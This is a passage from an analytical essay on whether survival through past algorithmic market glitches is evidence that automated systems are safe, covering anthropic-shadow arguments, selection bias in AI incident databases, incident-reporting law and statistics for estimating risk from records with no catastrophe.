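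Rejecting Thomas's principle is not enough to bring back the shadow. When Rose (2024) shared the paper on a forum, a reader, Trammell, worked through a world that lasts at most two years, where the yearly risk of a fatal eruption is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10. An observer in the second year should give the higher risk a probability of 5/14, or about 36%, under both the self-sampling and the self-indication assumption. The ordinary calculation, which ignores observers, gives the same number. Another reader, Finnveden, then added a second planet, and the self-sampling figure rose to 38.5%. Trammell attributed the difference to the doomsday argument, because the same gap exists in the first year, before anyone has survived anything.

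Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* finds that a full shadow appears only if there are many inhabited planets and each observer's reference class contains only those who live at the same point in their own planet's history. It is hard to say what "the same point" would mean for aliens. Bostrom, one of the three who named the shadow, has written that anthropic conclusions deserve respect only if they do not depend much on the choice of reference class.

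A simpler defence is that we should never be surprised to exist, and so should take our survival as given. Crisford tests this with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and live. If survival is no evidence, you should not care which gun you use in a second round. But a player who plans to keep the same gun survives both rounds about half the time, and one who plans to switch survives about 1 time in 1,000. Jonas Moss, who had argued in the comments for taking survival as given, conceded that his position looked incoherent, because he was ignoring the chance of dying when learning about the gun but counting it when deciding what to do. Another commenter, Howard, raised a similar objection to Thomas, using a jar of red and green balls, and withdrew it after writing a simulation.

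No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to answer Thomas by name, but several bear on the dispute. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose that a reasoner should consider both that someone with exactly the reasoner's memories exists and that the reasoner is that person. Existence then counts as evidence, as it does for Thomas. The second fact brings back the self-sampling assumption, but they argue that the choice of reference class makes no substantive difference as long as the class is large enough. That is hard to reconcile with the narrow class a full shadow requires. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) likewise grants that nobody could observe a lifeless world but denies that this explains why there is a living one.

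Others doubt that observers need special treatment. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that the same reasoning applies to any set of things that a selection process may have filtered. Some writers still use the idea of an anthropic shadow, including akarlin (2025) in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, where a commenter compared the idea to a belief in magic.

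### Thirty survived glitches

Jack knows how deadly eruptions are and wants to know how often they happen. Exchanges and regulators can count how often glitches happen, but nobody knows the runaway probability, which plays the part of 1 − Q. This difference matters because you can't learn anything from surviving about a chance you already know. *Datasets that change the odds you exist* illustrates this with a dinner party at which every guest must play a game with a revolver. If your revolver may have been empty, surviving is evidence that it was, but if you already know that every revolver has bullets in half its chambers, surviving gives you no new information about yours.

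None of the papers on the shadow treats this case, so the derivation below is new. It assumes that each glitch independently has the same probability r of running away, that a runaway glitch kills everyone, and that every value of r between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start. Thirty glitches have happened, and all of them stopped.

If survival counts as evidence, the probability of the record for a given r is (1 − r)^30. Bayes' rule turns the flat starting distribution into one with density 31(1 − r)^30, and its average is

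∫ r × 31(1 − r)^30 dr = 1/32.

The expected probability that a glitch runs away was 1/2 before the first glitch and is about 3% after 30. The risk over many glitches is still high, because on the same assumptions the chance that at least one of the next 30 runs away is 30/61, or 49%.

If we instead take survival as given, the evidence is the record that survivors see. Every survivor finds that all 30 glitches stopped, so the probability of that finding is 1 for every value of r. The record therefore leaves the starting distribution unchanged, and the expected runaway probability is still 1/2, as it would be after 3,000 such glitches.

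Even on this view, the number of glitches could be informative to someone who knew from another source how often they start. Suppose simulations showed that a certain market's programs set off a glitch in half of all months. Over 60 months, survivors would expect to find about 30 glitches in their past if none ever ran away, but only five or six if nine in ten did. Finding 30 would be strong evidence of a low runaway probability. In practice, most of what anyone knows about the frequency of glitches comes from the record itself, so there is little independent evidence to compare it with.

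Which answer is right depends on the view of evidence one takes:

- On Thomas's view it is 1/32. Jill would arrive at that figure after watching 30 glitches from Mars, and we have the same evidence as Jill.
- The self-indication assumption also gives 1/32, since it favours each value of r in proportion to the number of people it would leave in our position.
- The self-sampling assumption gives about 1/24 if the reference class is everyone who ever lives in a single civilization, the same number of people live between one glitch and the next, and only a runaway glitch can end it. The doomsday argument accounts for the increase.
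- If the reference class contains only people who have already come through 30 glitches, and many civilizations exist, the answer is 1/2. It is also 1/2 for anyone who holds that our existence should never surprise us.

The case against 1/2 is Crisford's argument about the guns. A regulator who believed it would consider a trading system that had come through 30 glitches no safer than an untried one. On the flat starting distribution, civilizations that kept the old system would survive the next glitch 31 times in 32, and those that replaced it would survive half the time. A theory of evidence that implies these policies are equally safe is a bad guide to choosing between them, so 1/32 is the better answer to the question as posed. It still depends on the flat starting distribution and on all 30 glitches being alike.

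The details of a record can also matter more than the number of survivals. A comment on *Anthropically Blind* describes a game in which a player flips several coins at once and dies if they all come up 1. The player starts at even odds on whether each coin always shows 0 or can also show 1. With two coins, once each has shown a 1 on a different flip, the player knows that both can, and the chance of dying on the next flip is 1 in 4, however many flips have passed safely. Glitches have a somewhat similar structure. In May 2010 the market-wide circuit breaker never triggered, but buyers came back. In October 1987, as Simons remembered it, there were no buyers. Each protection has been missing at least once, which a count of recoveries does not capture. Unlike the coins, markets have changed since 1987, and their protections may not fail independently.

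Survivors of near misses can also be in very different condition. A comment on *A Pin and a Balloon* contrasts a tank that is as good as any other, having come through a dozen battles because enemy fire happened to miss it, with an aeroplane that is full of holes and about to crash because it can fly but cannot land. A financial system could have come through the same number of glitches in either condition, so engineers and supervisors would have to judge which it resembles.

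### Disasters that would have left witnesses

Having survived biases the record only by excluding failures that would have left nobody to look back. People would have survived and remembered a wide range of disasters worse than any glitch on record. Smaller incidents may have gone unrecorded, but a glitch that wiped out a continent's bank records, or cut off electricity for a year and killed 100 million people, would be in the history books. The absence of such disasters is therefore evidence about the risk, even on the view that takes survival as given.

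The derivation above can show how much evidence. Let s be the share of runaway glitches that leave no one alive, so that the rest leave survivors who can read the record. For people who take survival as given, the probability of finding no disaster among 30 glitches is

((1 − r) / (1 − rs))^30.

If the runaway probability is 1 in 10, then for a believer in the shadow a clean record is certain if every runaway is total, 72% likely if nine in ten are, and 20% likely if half are. For someone who counts survival as evidence, it is 4% likely whatever share of runaways is total. So even a believer in the shadow should doubt a runaway probability of 1 in 10, unless almost every runaway would kill everyone.

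Some writers think the anthropic shadow also makes disasters that people survive less likely to appear in our record. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* extends the selection argument to any threat that would have left a much smaller population, because fewer people would then be around to observe the aftermath. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD*, which is about whether nuclear deterrence deserves credit for the peaceful end of the Cold War, argues that this effect is limited. Peace is over-represented roughly by the ratio of today's population to the population that would exist after a war. The closer the two populations are in size, the stronger the evidence our peaceful history gives for deterrence.

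That ratio would have to be extreme to make the evidence worthless. Suppose each glitch has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a disaster that everyone knows is survivable, and that a history with one or more such disasters ends with a tenth of the population. If you reason as a random person drawn from all the possible histories, the probability of finding yourself with a clean record of 30 glitches rises from 4% to 31%. A clean record is then still evidence of safety, though weaker.

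*We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again is a fallacy* tests the effect by simulating 100,000 worlds that grow and suffer random disasters, some of which kill everyone. When disasters do no lasting damage to growth, an average observer who estimates the risk of survivable disasters from history gets it nearly right, because most worlds recover to about the population they would have had anyway. When severe disasters do lasting damage, average observers put the chance of the worst survivable ones at about half its true value. The essay presents this as a warning, but doubling an estimate is a modest correction compared with the factor of 5.5 in Ćirković's example, and the correction for events that nobody survives has no upper limit. The essay notes that other settings could give a larger effect.

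Survivorship bias also builds up only over time, while extinction is possible. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) does not correct its data on war deaths for survivorship because the chance of a conflict that affected all of mankind was negligible until about 1960, though it has since become considerably higher. Automated systems are at an earlier stage. A stock market crash in 2010, for example, could not have killed everyone, so survival has filtered almost nothing out of the record of glitches. The record is therefore largely free of this bias, but it comes from a period when the worst outcome was hardly possible.

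The absence of survivable disasters from the record is evidence about extinction-level failures only if the two kinds have a common cause. Asteroid impacts of different sizes do, since asteroids range from dust to bodies many kilometres across, and small ones are far more common. If impacts that could kill everyone were frequent, impacts that could kill half of humanity would be more frequent still, and we would know about them. For glitches, suppose that survivable disasters are ten times as common as total ones. Thirty glitches without a disaster then put the chance of a survivable disaster at roughly 1/32 per glitch, even taking our survival as given, and the chance of a total one at roughly 1/320. The factor of ten is only an assumption, and it can't be estimated from a record that contains neither kind of disaster.

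People have applied the same reasoning to a real danger, nuclear war during the Cold War. *Nuclear war anthropics* quotes an exchange in which the podcast host Julia Galef told the philosopher Toby Ord that she would have given many of the near misses a 25% chance of ending in war. Ten such near misses would leave less than a 6% chance of avoiding war, which Galef took as a reason to doubt the estimates. The post asks why neither of them considered the shadow instead. One commenter replied that a nuclear war would probably have left survivors in many places, so if the near misses had been that dangerous, we should expect to find ourselves living after a war. The commenter acknowledged that the peaceful history contains many more people, and another guessed that a war with a billion deaths would leave a tenth as many people interested in such questions. The answer therefore depends again on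 the ratio between the populations of the peaceful and post-war histories. In *The Precipice*, Ord writes that selection does not seem to have distorted the historical record much.

Vacuum decay has no small version, and some automated failures may not have one either. A cascade of forced sales or power cuts grows by spreading and would normally do serious regional damage before it did global damage, so the lack of regional disasters is reassuring about global ones. But if people can only stop a failure at once or not at all, no regional disaster would come first. The only relevant fact about 30 clean cases is then that civilization survived them, and the estimate goes back to 1/32 for those who count survival as evidence and 1/2 for those who do not.

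## Which glitches get recorded and studied

The third premise of the argument from past glitches is that the recorded failures are a fair sample of all the failures that automated systems produce. The need for civilization to survive a failure has kept almost none out of the record so far, but the ways people find and report failures regularly keep some out. A failure is recorded only if a journalist hears of it, a firm admits to it, or a researcher writes a rule that picks it out of millions of trades, and each of these routes favours some failures over others.

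### Named crashes and counted ones

Most writing about machine-speed glitches returns to fewer than a dozen events, such as the Flash Crash, the pound's overnight fall in 2016 and the jump in Lyft's shares in 2024. People remember them because they were large or had an odd cause. Collecting a fairer sample requires a rule that a computer can apply to every trade, whether or not anyone noticed the event.

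The usual rule comes from Nanex, a US market-data company. It defines an ultrafast extreme event as a price change of more than 0.8% that goes in one direction, takes more than ten trades and finishes within 1.5 seconds. If a $50 share falls to $49.55 in one second over a dozen trades, each at a lower price than the last, the fall counts. The time limit leaves people almost no chance to step in. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) point out in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* that even a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to see that her king is in checkmate. Using nearly the same rule, they found 18,520 events in share prices between 2006 and 2011, or more than ten per trading day.

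Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, applied the Nanex rule to 100 heavily traded US stocks and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Allowing two seconds instead of 1.5 added less than 12% in either year, so the exact time limit matters little. Much of the rise between the two years came from a single day, January 28, 2021, when they counted 492 events, 444 of them in the shares of American Airlines. A short squeeze took place that week, in which a rising price forced people who had bet against a share to buy it, pushing the price up further. Without that stock on that day, the total for 2021 is 1,017, about twice the 2014 figure instead of nearly three times. Because so many of the 1,461 events came from one stock on one day, they are not all separate pieces of evidence.

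The counted events are mostly small. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2017) found 5,529 events in S&P 500 stocks in 2007 and 2008, and only 1.1% of the crashes and 1.7% of the upward spikes moved the price by more than 5%. None of them did lasting harm, but Simons's remark that the market "came right back" fits them less well than it fits the well-known crashes. About a quarter had almost reversed after one trade, but within 100 trades fewer than 40% had recovered completely, and about 30% had recovered less than a fifth of the move. Some of these prices may have come back later, since 100 trades can pass quickly in a busy stock, and others may not have come back because the new price was the right one.

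### What the counting rules leave out

The Flash Crash took minutes, so as a whole it fails the 1.5-second test. So do the three-minute fall in S&P 500 futures in December 2018 and the 2016 fall in the pound. The list of named crashes, which are large, slow events that people noticed, therefore hardly overlaps with the systematic counts of small, fast events that almost nobody noticed. A large event fast enough to pass the test would appear in both, but a ten-second, 3% fall in an obscure stock would appear in neither. The counts also require the price to move in one direction throughout, so a single upward trade can split a long fall into pieces too small to count.

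The counts also cover only shares, not currencies, bonds, cryptocurrencies, power grids or warehouse software. Even these samples lean towards firms that did well. Braun and colleagues included only S&P 500 stocks that traded continuously through 2007 and 2008, which excludes Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that filed for bankruptcy in September 2008. Financial firms produced nearly half of the events in their sample, and the weekly count surged around Lehman's failure. Morgan Stanley, which survived, had 717 events. As with Wald's bombers, this study of crashes and recoveries leaves out the stocks that never recovered.

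The rule also includes events that may not be machine-speed glitches. Johnson and colleagues argue that below about one second, programs compete without people and crowd into the same few strategies, which produces sudden jumps. As evidence, they show that the sizes of events lasting more than a second follow a regular pattern, which breaks when faster events are included. Braun and colleagues looked for a simpler cause and found that in 57% of crashes and 60% of spikes, a single market order (an order to trade at once at whatever price is available) moved the best quoted price by at least 0.5%. A person can place such an order. Goldman Sachs had 124 events in 2008 and Apple had nine. Braun and colleagues attribute the difference to Apple's denser supply of standing offers, which could absorb a large order.

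Braun and colleagues had timestamps only to the nearest second, though these events last a fraction of a second. Henrichs and colleagues had much finer data and also found that one large price jump often accounts for most of an event. They think traders cancel their standing offers, leaving gaps that the next order jumps across. Most of their events came just after the market opened at 9:30 a.m. or closed at 4:00 p.m., when there are few offers. Since both people and programs cancel offers, they conclude that it does not much matter which kind of trader was responsible. It does matter for the argument from past glitches, because a single order landing in a thin market is weak evidence about what happens when programs react to one another. If a large share of these events are of that kind, the useful sample is smaller than the totals.

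### Six filters between a failure and a database

Exchanges store every trade, but for most automated failures outside share trading, researchers have to rely on collections of news reports. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, where editors check them. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news stories. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor. The OECD figure includes some double counting because its software groups articles only within a four-day window, so a story that newspapers return to a month later can become a second incident.

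Mengesha and colleagues describe the way into such a database as a funnel with six filters:

- Detection: the harm happens and someone is able to notice it.
- Attribution: someone recognises it as a failure of an AI system.
- Recording: someone makes a record, and the record survives.
- Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
- Capture: the database picks up the report.
- Scope: the event fits the database's definition of an incident.

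The biases at these stages multiply. The table illustrates this with invented pass rates for 1,000 hypothetical cases of a chatbot publicly insulting a customer and 1,000 hypothetical cases of a trading program misfiring at a private fund.

| Stage | Chatbot insult: pass rate | Cases left | Trading fault: pass rate | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 95% | 950 | 90% | 900 |
| Attribution | 90% | 855 | 50% | 450 |
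| Recording | 95% | 812 | 90% | 405 |
| Disclosure | 90% | 731 | 5% | 20 |
| Capture | 90% | 658 | 50% | 10 |
| Scope | 95% | 625 | 80% | 8 |

The two kinds of failure are equally common, but the database records 77 insults for every trading fault, so a reader could easily conclude that trading programs seldom go wrong. If funds disclosed half of their faults instead of 5%, the number of trading faults recorded would rise from 8 to about 81, still far short of the 625 insults, because the other filters would remain. Several mild filters can together exclude most cases. If 70% of cases pass each stage, only 12% reach the database.

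### How much the databases miss

Self-driving cars allow a direct check on incident records, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The database gained at most four incidents a month, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12 (1 is perfect agreement), and shifting one of them by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not help much. Some of the mismatch comes from scope, since the database also covers crashes outside California and cars that a human driver was supervising. But the difference in scope is unlikely to explain why the database had no incidents in more than half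 of the months.

The gap can be far wider where the harm is private. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots responded badly to US users who raised suicide or self-harm. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using figures OpenAI had published about its own users, they estimated that 2.4 million conversations went badly in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The estimate is rough because it assumes that other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's. A raw count can also mislead about the direction of a risk. Entries rose sixfold, but the researchers estimate that conversations on the subject tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to about a third.

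The best-known financial-market omission is the plunge of August 5, 2024, when Japan's Nikkei 225 index lost 12.4%, its worst day since October 1987, and US shares also fell sharply. The Nikkei rose 10.2% the next day. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) reports that a December 2024 search of the main AI incident databases found neither the plunge nor several algorithmic-trading incidents that news outlets or regulators had described. The paper's abstract says the IMF linked the plunge to algorithmic trading, but the body says only that IMF official Adrian suggested AI-driven strategies may have influenced it. On that weaker wording, the plunge may have failed the attribution filter for a good reason, since nobody had shown that an AI system caused it. The AI Incident Database does include the Flash Crash, on which two US regulators published a long joint report.

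Gupta and colleagues think such gaps are built into the way incidents are reported. Financial firms report trading incidents to regulators in confidence, and regulators keep the reports private to avoid unsettling markets, exposing firms' methods or helping predatory traders. Gupta and colleagues propose a database that regulators would fill themselves, with the times of incidents removed to protect the firms. This would reveal many hidden failures, but without the times, researchers couldn't tell whether ten failures happened in ten different years or in the same minute, which they would need to know to judge the risk of a cascade.

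Company filings do little to fill the gaps. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to the SEC filings of the companies involved, which must disclose risks that matter to investors. In half of the incidents, the company had not mentioned that type of risk before the incident and did not mention it in its next filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The matching was lenient, because a general warning about faulty AI output counted as disclosure of any incident of that type. The share of incidents whose risk type went unmentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Filings covered the risk type in two-thirds of system failures, the category closest to a glitch, which is better than for most categories. Still, 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents they collected involved no company registered with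 the SEC, so no filing could have covered them.

Because Allmendinger and colleagues started from incidents already in public databases, they could measure what the filings omit but not what the databases omit. Epidemiologists use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose one list has 200 incidents, another has 100, and 20 appear on both. The first list has caught a fifth of the incidents on the second. If the lists are independent, it has probably caught about a fifth of all incidents, so there are about 1,000. But the AI databases draw on many of the same news stories, so they overlap more than independent lists would, and the method would underestimate the total. It also cannot count failures that had no chance of appearing on either list, such as a fault that a fund never mentioned to anyone.

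*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier collections of incidents as small, hand-curated and uneven in their sources. It builds a much larger one by screening more than 670 million news articles in several languages. This wider coverage should bring in many incidents that English-language editors overlooked, but it still misses failures that never reached the news.

### Which way the selection cuts

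When small failures go unrecorded, the typical failure looks worse than it is. Suppose automated systems produce 9,000 trivial failures, 900 moderate ones and 100 severe ones, and that news reports cover 1%, 20% and 50% of them. The record then has 90 trivial, 180 moderate and 50 severe failures. Severe ones are 1% of all failures but 16% of the recorded ones. An optimist can fairly object to this exaggeration, and the missing small failures also distort estimates of how heavy the tail is.

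That complaint supports less optimism than it may seem to, because counting more small glitches lowers the estimated risk of each one without lowering the risk per year. If the 18,520 events that Johnson and colleagues counted could each have run away, the formula that gave a runaway probability of 1/32 after 30 glitches without a runaway would give 1/18,522. But a fuller count also means more glitches to come. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least one of the next 18,520 runs away is 50%, almost the same as it was for the next 30. It is also doubtful that every event counted could have run away, since one was a 0.9% dip in a single company's shares.

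Secrecy works in the other direction, because it can hide large failures. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, sent out many unintended orders and lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The public learned of it because the orders disrupted prices on a public exchange and Knight had to inform its shareholders. A private fund that lost the same amount in contracts negotiated directly with a few banks could settle with them and say nothing. If only 5% of the severe failures in the example above came to light, the record would have five of them among 275 entries, or 1.8%. That is close to the true 1% only because two errors happen to offset each other, and a researcher who found the proportion believable would not know that 95 severe failures were missing.

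Firms could not hide a disaster, so the second premise, that every glitch stopped in time, does not depend on their honesty. But firms and regulators can conceal how close a glitch came to causing one. If an emergency loan over a weekend stopped a chain of defaults, outsiders may see only normal trading on Monday. Such cases would be stronger evidence about the runaway probability than thousands of small price jumps, but they are also the ones that the people involved have the most reason to keep private.

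Only some recorded failures are studied in depth, because a detailed study needs intact data and usually an official inquiry. The Flash Crash had both, partly because the exchanges kept working and their records survived, but most AI incidents have neither. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that those responsible had responded publicly to only 5.8% of new incidents in the AI Incident Database, and that news reports seldom have enough technical detail for developers to learn from. The paper contrasts this with the first death of a pedestrian in a self-driving car crash, where a researcher could identify 24 sources of risk because official investigators had published their findings. A failure that corrupted its own records, or ended in years of lawsuits, would be much harder to study. As a result, experts know a good deal about how failures stop, from cases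 that stopped quickly and cleanly, but much less about what happens when the usual safeguards fail.

### A crash that never happened

Besides losing real events to selection, a record of glitches can gain events that never happened. *AI Agents Cause First Major Financial Trading Incident* (2026), a post on the website of CallSphere, a company that sells AI voice agents, describes an "Agent Flash Crash" on March 11, 2026. According to the post, the S&P 500 fell 2.3% in 47 seconds at 10:23 a.m. because trading agents at six or more firms reacted alike to one analyst's report, and it recovered within four minutes. The post includes stock prices, quotations from well-known financiers and a list of articles in Reuters, Bloomberg and other outlets.

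The crash described in the post did not happen. AP's *US stock market remains calm, even as oil prices rise* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 ended that day 0.1% lower, and it does not mention a crash. At 11:35 a.m. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) put the index 0.4% down and near its low for the day, so it could not have been 2.3% down an hour earlier. The post also quotes plans announced four days later by "SEC Chair Caroline Crenshaw", but Crenshaw had left the agency by January 2, when Atkins, Peirce and Uyeda (2026) published their *Statement On Departure Of SEC Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw*. Paul Atkins was chairman then, and a letter from House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026) addressed him as chairman in April. The post puts the total loss at $500 million, but the companies in the S&P 500 are together worth tens of trillions of dollars, so a 2.3% fall would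 erase more than $1 trillion.

A story like this is dangerous to a record because it is so plausible. It follows a sequence many experts have predicted, in which agents act alike, buyers withdraw, prices collapse and bargain hunters bring them back. Adding it to the list of glitches would supply one more quick recovery in support of the reassuring view, and also what would look like the first proof that AI agents can crash a market. The six filters explain how real events drop out of a database, but none tests whether a reported event took place. Zhang and colleagues' software keeps an article only if it identifies an actor, a type of incident, an AI system and a time or place. CallSphere's story includes all of these, with times given to the second.

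### What compulsory reporting would change

California law requires companies to report even minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. Companies must also report how many miles their cars drove, so researchers can calculate a rate and distinguish safer cars from fewer trips. Using those mileage figures, Abraham and colleagues found that the number of incidents in the news-based database had stayed flat while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, although this could have been due to chance.

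The EU's AI Act creates a broader duty to report. Under Article 73, providers of "high-risk" AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and under Article 55, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report them to the EU's AI Office. As passed in 2024, the Act applied this duty to general-purpose models from August 2025 and to high-risk systems from August 2026, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of the high-risk rules. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the reports go to different bodies and that nobody has to combine or publish them. Researchers outside government may therefore see no more than they do now.

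The Act would also miss most of the glitches discussed here. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the safety of electricity supply, but not algorithmic trading. For critical infrastructure, a disruption counts as a serious incident only if it is both serious and irreversible. A blackout that engineers reversed within the hour would not qualify on that basis, though it might if it injured someone or seriously damaged property. A register built on this definition would collect the failures that did not recover and leave out many that did, which is the opposite fault to that of a list of glitches. Dividing the number of failures in the register by the number of glitches in the list would not give the probability that a glitch runs away, because the two would cover different industries and years.

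US rules are narrower still. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to a few developers of the most advanced models and covers only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires the reports to be public, and Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction with compulsory AI incident reporting as of May 2026. None of these laws applies retroactively, so even the best new register would contain no glitches from between the Flash Crash and the day the register opened.

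## How little a short record without disaster proves

The fourth premise of the argument from past glitches is that the record is long enough that a catastrophic failure would have appeared in it if such failures were at all common. Better reporting could reveal more glitches without making the record any longer. Johnson and colleagues found ultrafast extreme events in share prices from 2006 onwards, so the record of machine-speed stock trading is about 20 years long. Even 20 years is generous, because programs took over trading only gradually. By 2019 they handled 92% of US share volume, according to a figure that Henrichs and colleagues cite.

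### The rule of three

Suppose that catastrophes follow a Poisson model, meaning that they happen at random at a steady average rate of λ per year and one does not make another more or less likely. If we divide T years into n short slices, each with a chance λT/n of a catastrophe, the chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − λT/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λT) as the slices get shorter. If catastrophes happen once every 20 years on average, the chance of 20 years without one is e^(−1), or about 37%.

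At a high enough rate, a clean record would be surprising. The usual convention puts the line at 5%, and the rate at which a clean record has only a 5% chance is the 95% upper limit. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, which is very nearly 3, so the limit is

λ ≈ 3/T.

Doctors call this the rule of three and apply it to patients instead of years. If none of n patients had a complication, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. Eypasch et al. (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no deaths from keyhole operations, and added that n should be above 30. After 100 such operations with no deaths, the upper limit on the risk of death is still about 3%.

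For 20 years of machine-speed trading without a catastrophe, the upper limit is 3/20, or 0.15 catastrophes a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%. So the fourth premise holds only if "common" means more often than about once in seven years. Lowering the limit to one catastrophe in a thousand years would take 3,000 years without one.

The 78% is an upper limit, not a forecast. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a paper on self-driving cars, explains that if the true rate were above such a limit, a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance. That does not make a rate near the limit likely. A clean 20 years has an 82% chance if catastrophes come once a century, and is almost certain if they come once in a million years. The record therefore favours the second rate over the first by only about 1.2 to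 1, so deciding which is nearer the truth takes other evidence.

Treating the upper limit as an estimate can also make a danger look smaller. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes how Smith's newborn daughter became the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 13,000 for the rate of false positives. If that were the actual rate, the baby would have had about a 2% chance of having the disorder. The paper's best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, gives about 5%. The higher false positive rate seemed cautious but made the disorder look less likely. A regulator who took 0.15 a year as the risk of today's markets would make the same mistake, since almost any untried system would look safe by comparison.

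Combining several of the rule's limits is another misuse, and an optimist can fairly object to it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent safeguards to fail at once, and each has passed 100 tests. The rule gives each safeguard a limit of 3%, and multiplying the three limits gives a figure far more pessimistic than a 95% limit on the combined risk.

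### The flat prior and its rivals

To get a probability of disaster in the next ten years, instead of a limit on its rate, we need a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible rates before seeing the record. The calculations below count survival as evidence, which is the better of the two views on anthropic bias.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out the result for software that has run without failing. They started with a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible. After T clean years, Bayes' rule turns it into a distribution with density T e^(−λT). The chance of getting through t more years at a given rate is e^(−λt), and averaging over all the rates gives

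∫ e^(−λt) × T e^(−λT) dλ = T/(T + t).

If a system has run for T years without failing, the chance that it will run for another t years is T/(T + t). The chance that it will run as long again is therefore one half, however long the record. After 20 years of trading without a catastrophe, the chance of ten more is 20/30, which leaves a 33% chance of a catastrophe within those ten years.

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about civil airliners, in which regulators wanted catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion hours of flight. On this formula, a system has even odds of running for another billion hours without failure only after it has already done so for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion without using a prior. They considered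 a system allowed at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take an average of 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Both pairs assumed a constant failure rate, and Butler and Finelli noted that a changing rate would require even more testing.

The flat prior has an odd feature, which is that it gives as much weight to rates between 1,000 and 1,001 catastrophes a year as to rates between zero and one. Littlewood and Strigini themselves called it rather unrealistic. They also gave a general formula for a family of priors with two settings, a and b. Roughly speaking, such a prior is as strong as having already seen a catastrophes in b years. The chance of t more clean years after T clean ones is then

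((b + T)/(b + T + t))^a.

The flat prior has a = 1 and b = 0. Statisticians often prefer the Jeffreys prior, which has a = 0.5 and b = 0. The table uses the formula to give the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years.

| Prior belief | Chance before seeing the record | Chance after 20 clean years |
|---|---|---|
| Flat (a = 1, b = 0) | close to 100% | 33% |
| Jeffreys (a = 0.5, b = 0) | close to 100% | 18% |
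| About one a century (a = 1, b = 100) | 9.1% | 7.7% |
| About one in a thousand years (a = 1, b = 1,000) | 0.99% | 0.97% |

The record has a large effect only on people who began by thinking a catastrophe almost certain, and it hardly changes the beliefs of those who began with moderate ones. Making the prior as vague as possible doesn't avoid having to choose one. As a and b both approach zero, the formula gives a chance of catastrophe that also approaches zero, whatever the length of the clean record. Littlewood and Strigini showed that the prediction breaks down when both are exactly zero.

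Suppose a program must have a 50% chance of running a million hours without failure, and engineers have tested it for a thousand hours and seen no failures. In one example of a prior that would justify accepting the program, the engineers would have had to believe before the test that it had a 46% chance of lasting the million hours. The test would have raised their estimate by only four percentage points.

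An informed prior can make a short record without disaster more reassuring. Winkler and colleagues discuss a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before an X-ray, which had caused no serious reaction in 167 people. The rule of three puts an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. But someone who expected the new agent to resemble the old one, and thought a risk above 0.75% unlikely, would put the chance of a reaction in the next patient at only 0.022%. Winkler and colleagues prefer this estimate because they think people should use all they know. That prior drew on the old agent's long record, which included reactions. Runaway glitches have no predecessor with a comparable record, so a low prior has to come from an argument about how markets work, such as Cowen's claim that purely technical crashes limit themselves.

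An argument like Cowen's may imply that a runaway is impossible, which is a stronger claim than that it is rare. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought engineers should treat this possibility separately, as the probability that a system has no dangerous faults. Suppose you give Cowen's mechanism a 50% chance of ruling out catastrophe entirely, and expect one catastrophe a century if it does not. Twenty years without a catastrophe then raise your confidence in the mechanism to 55%.

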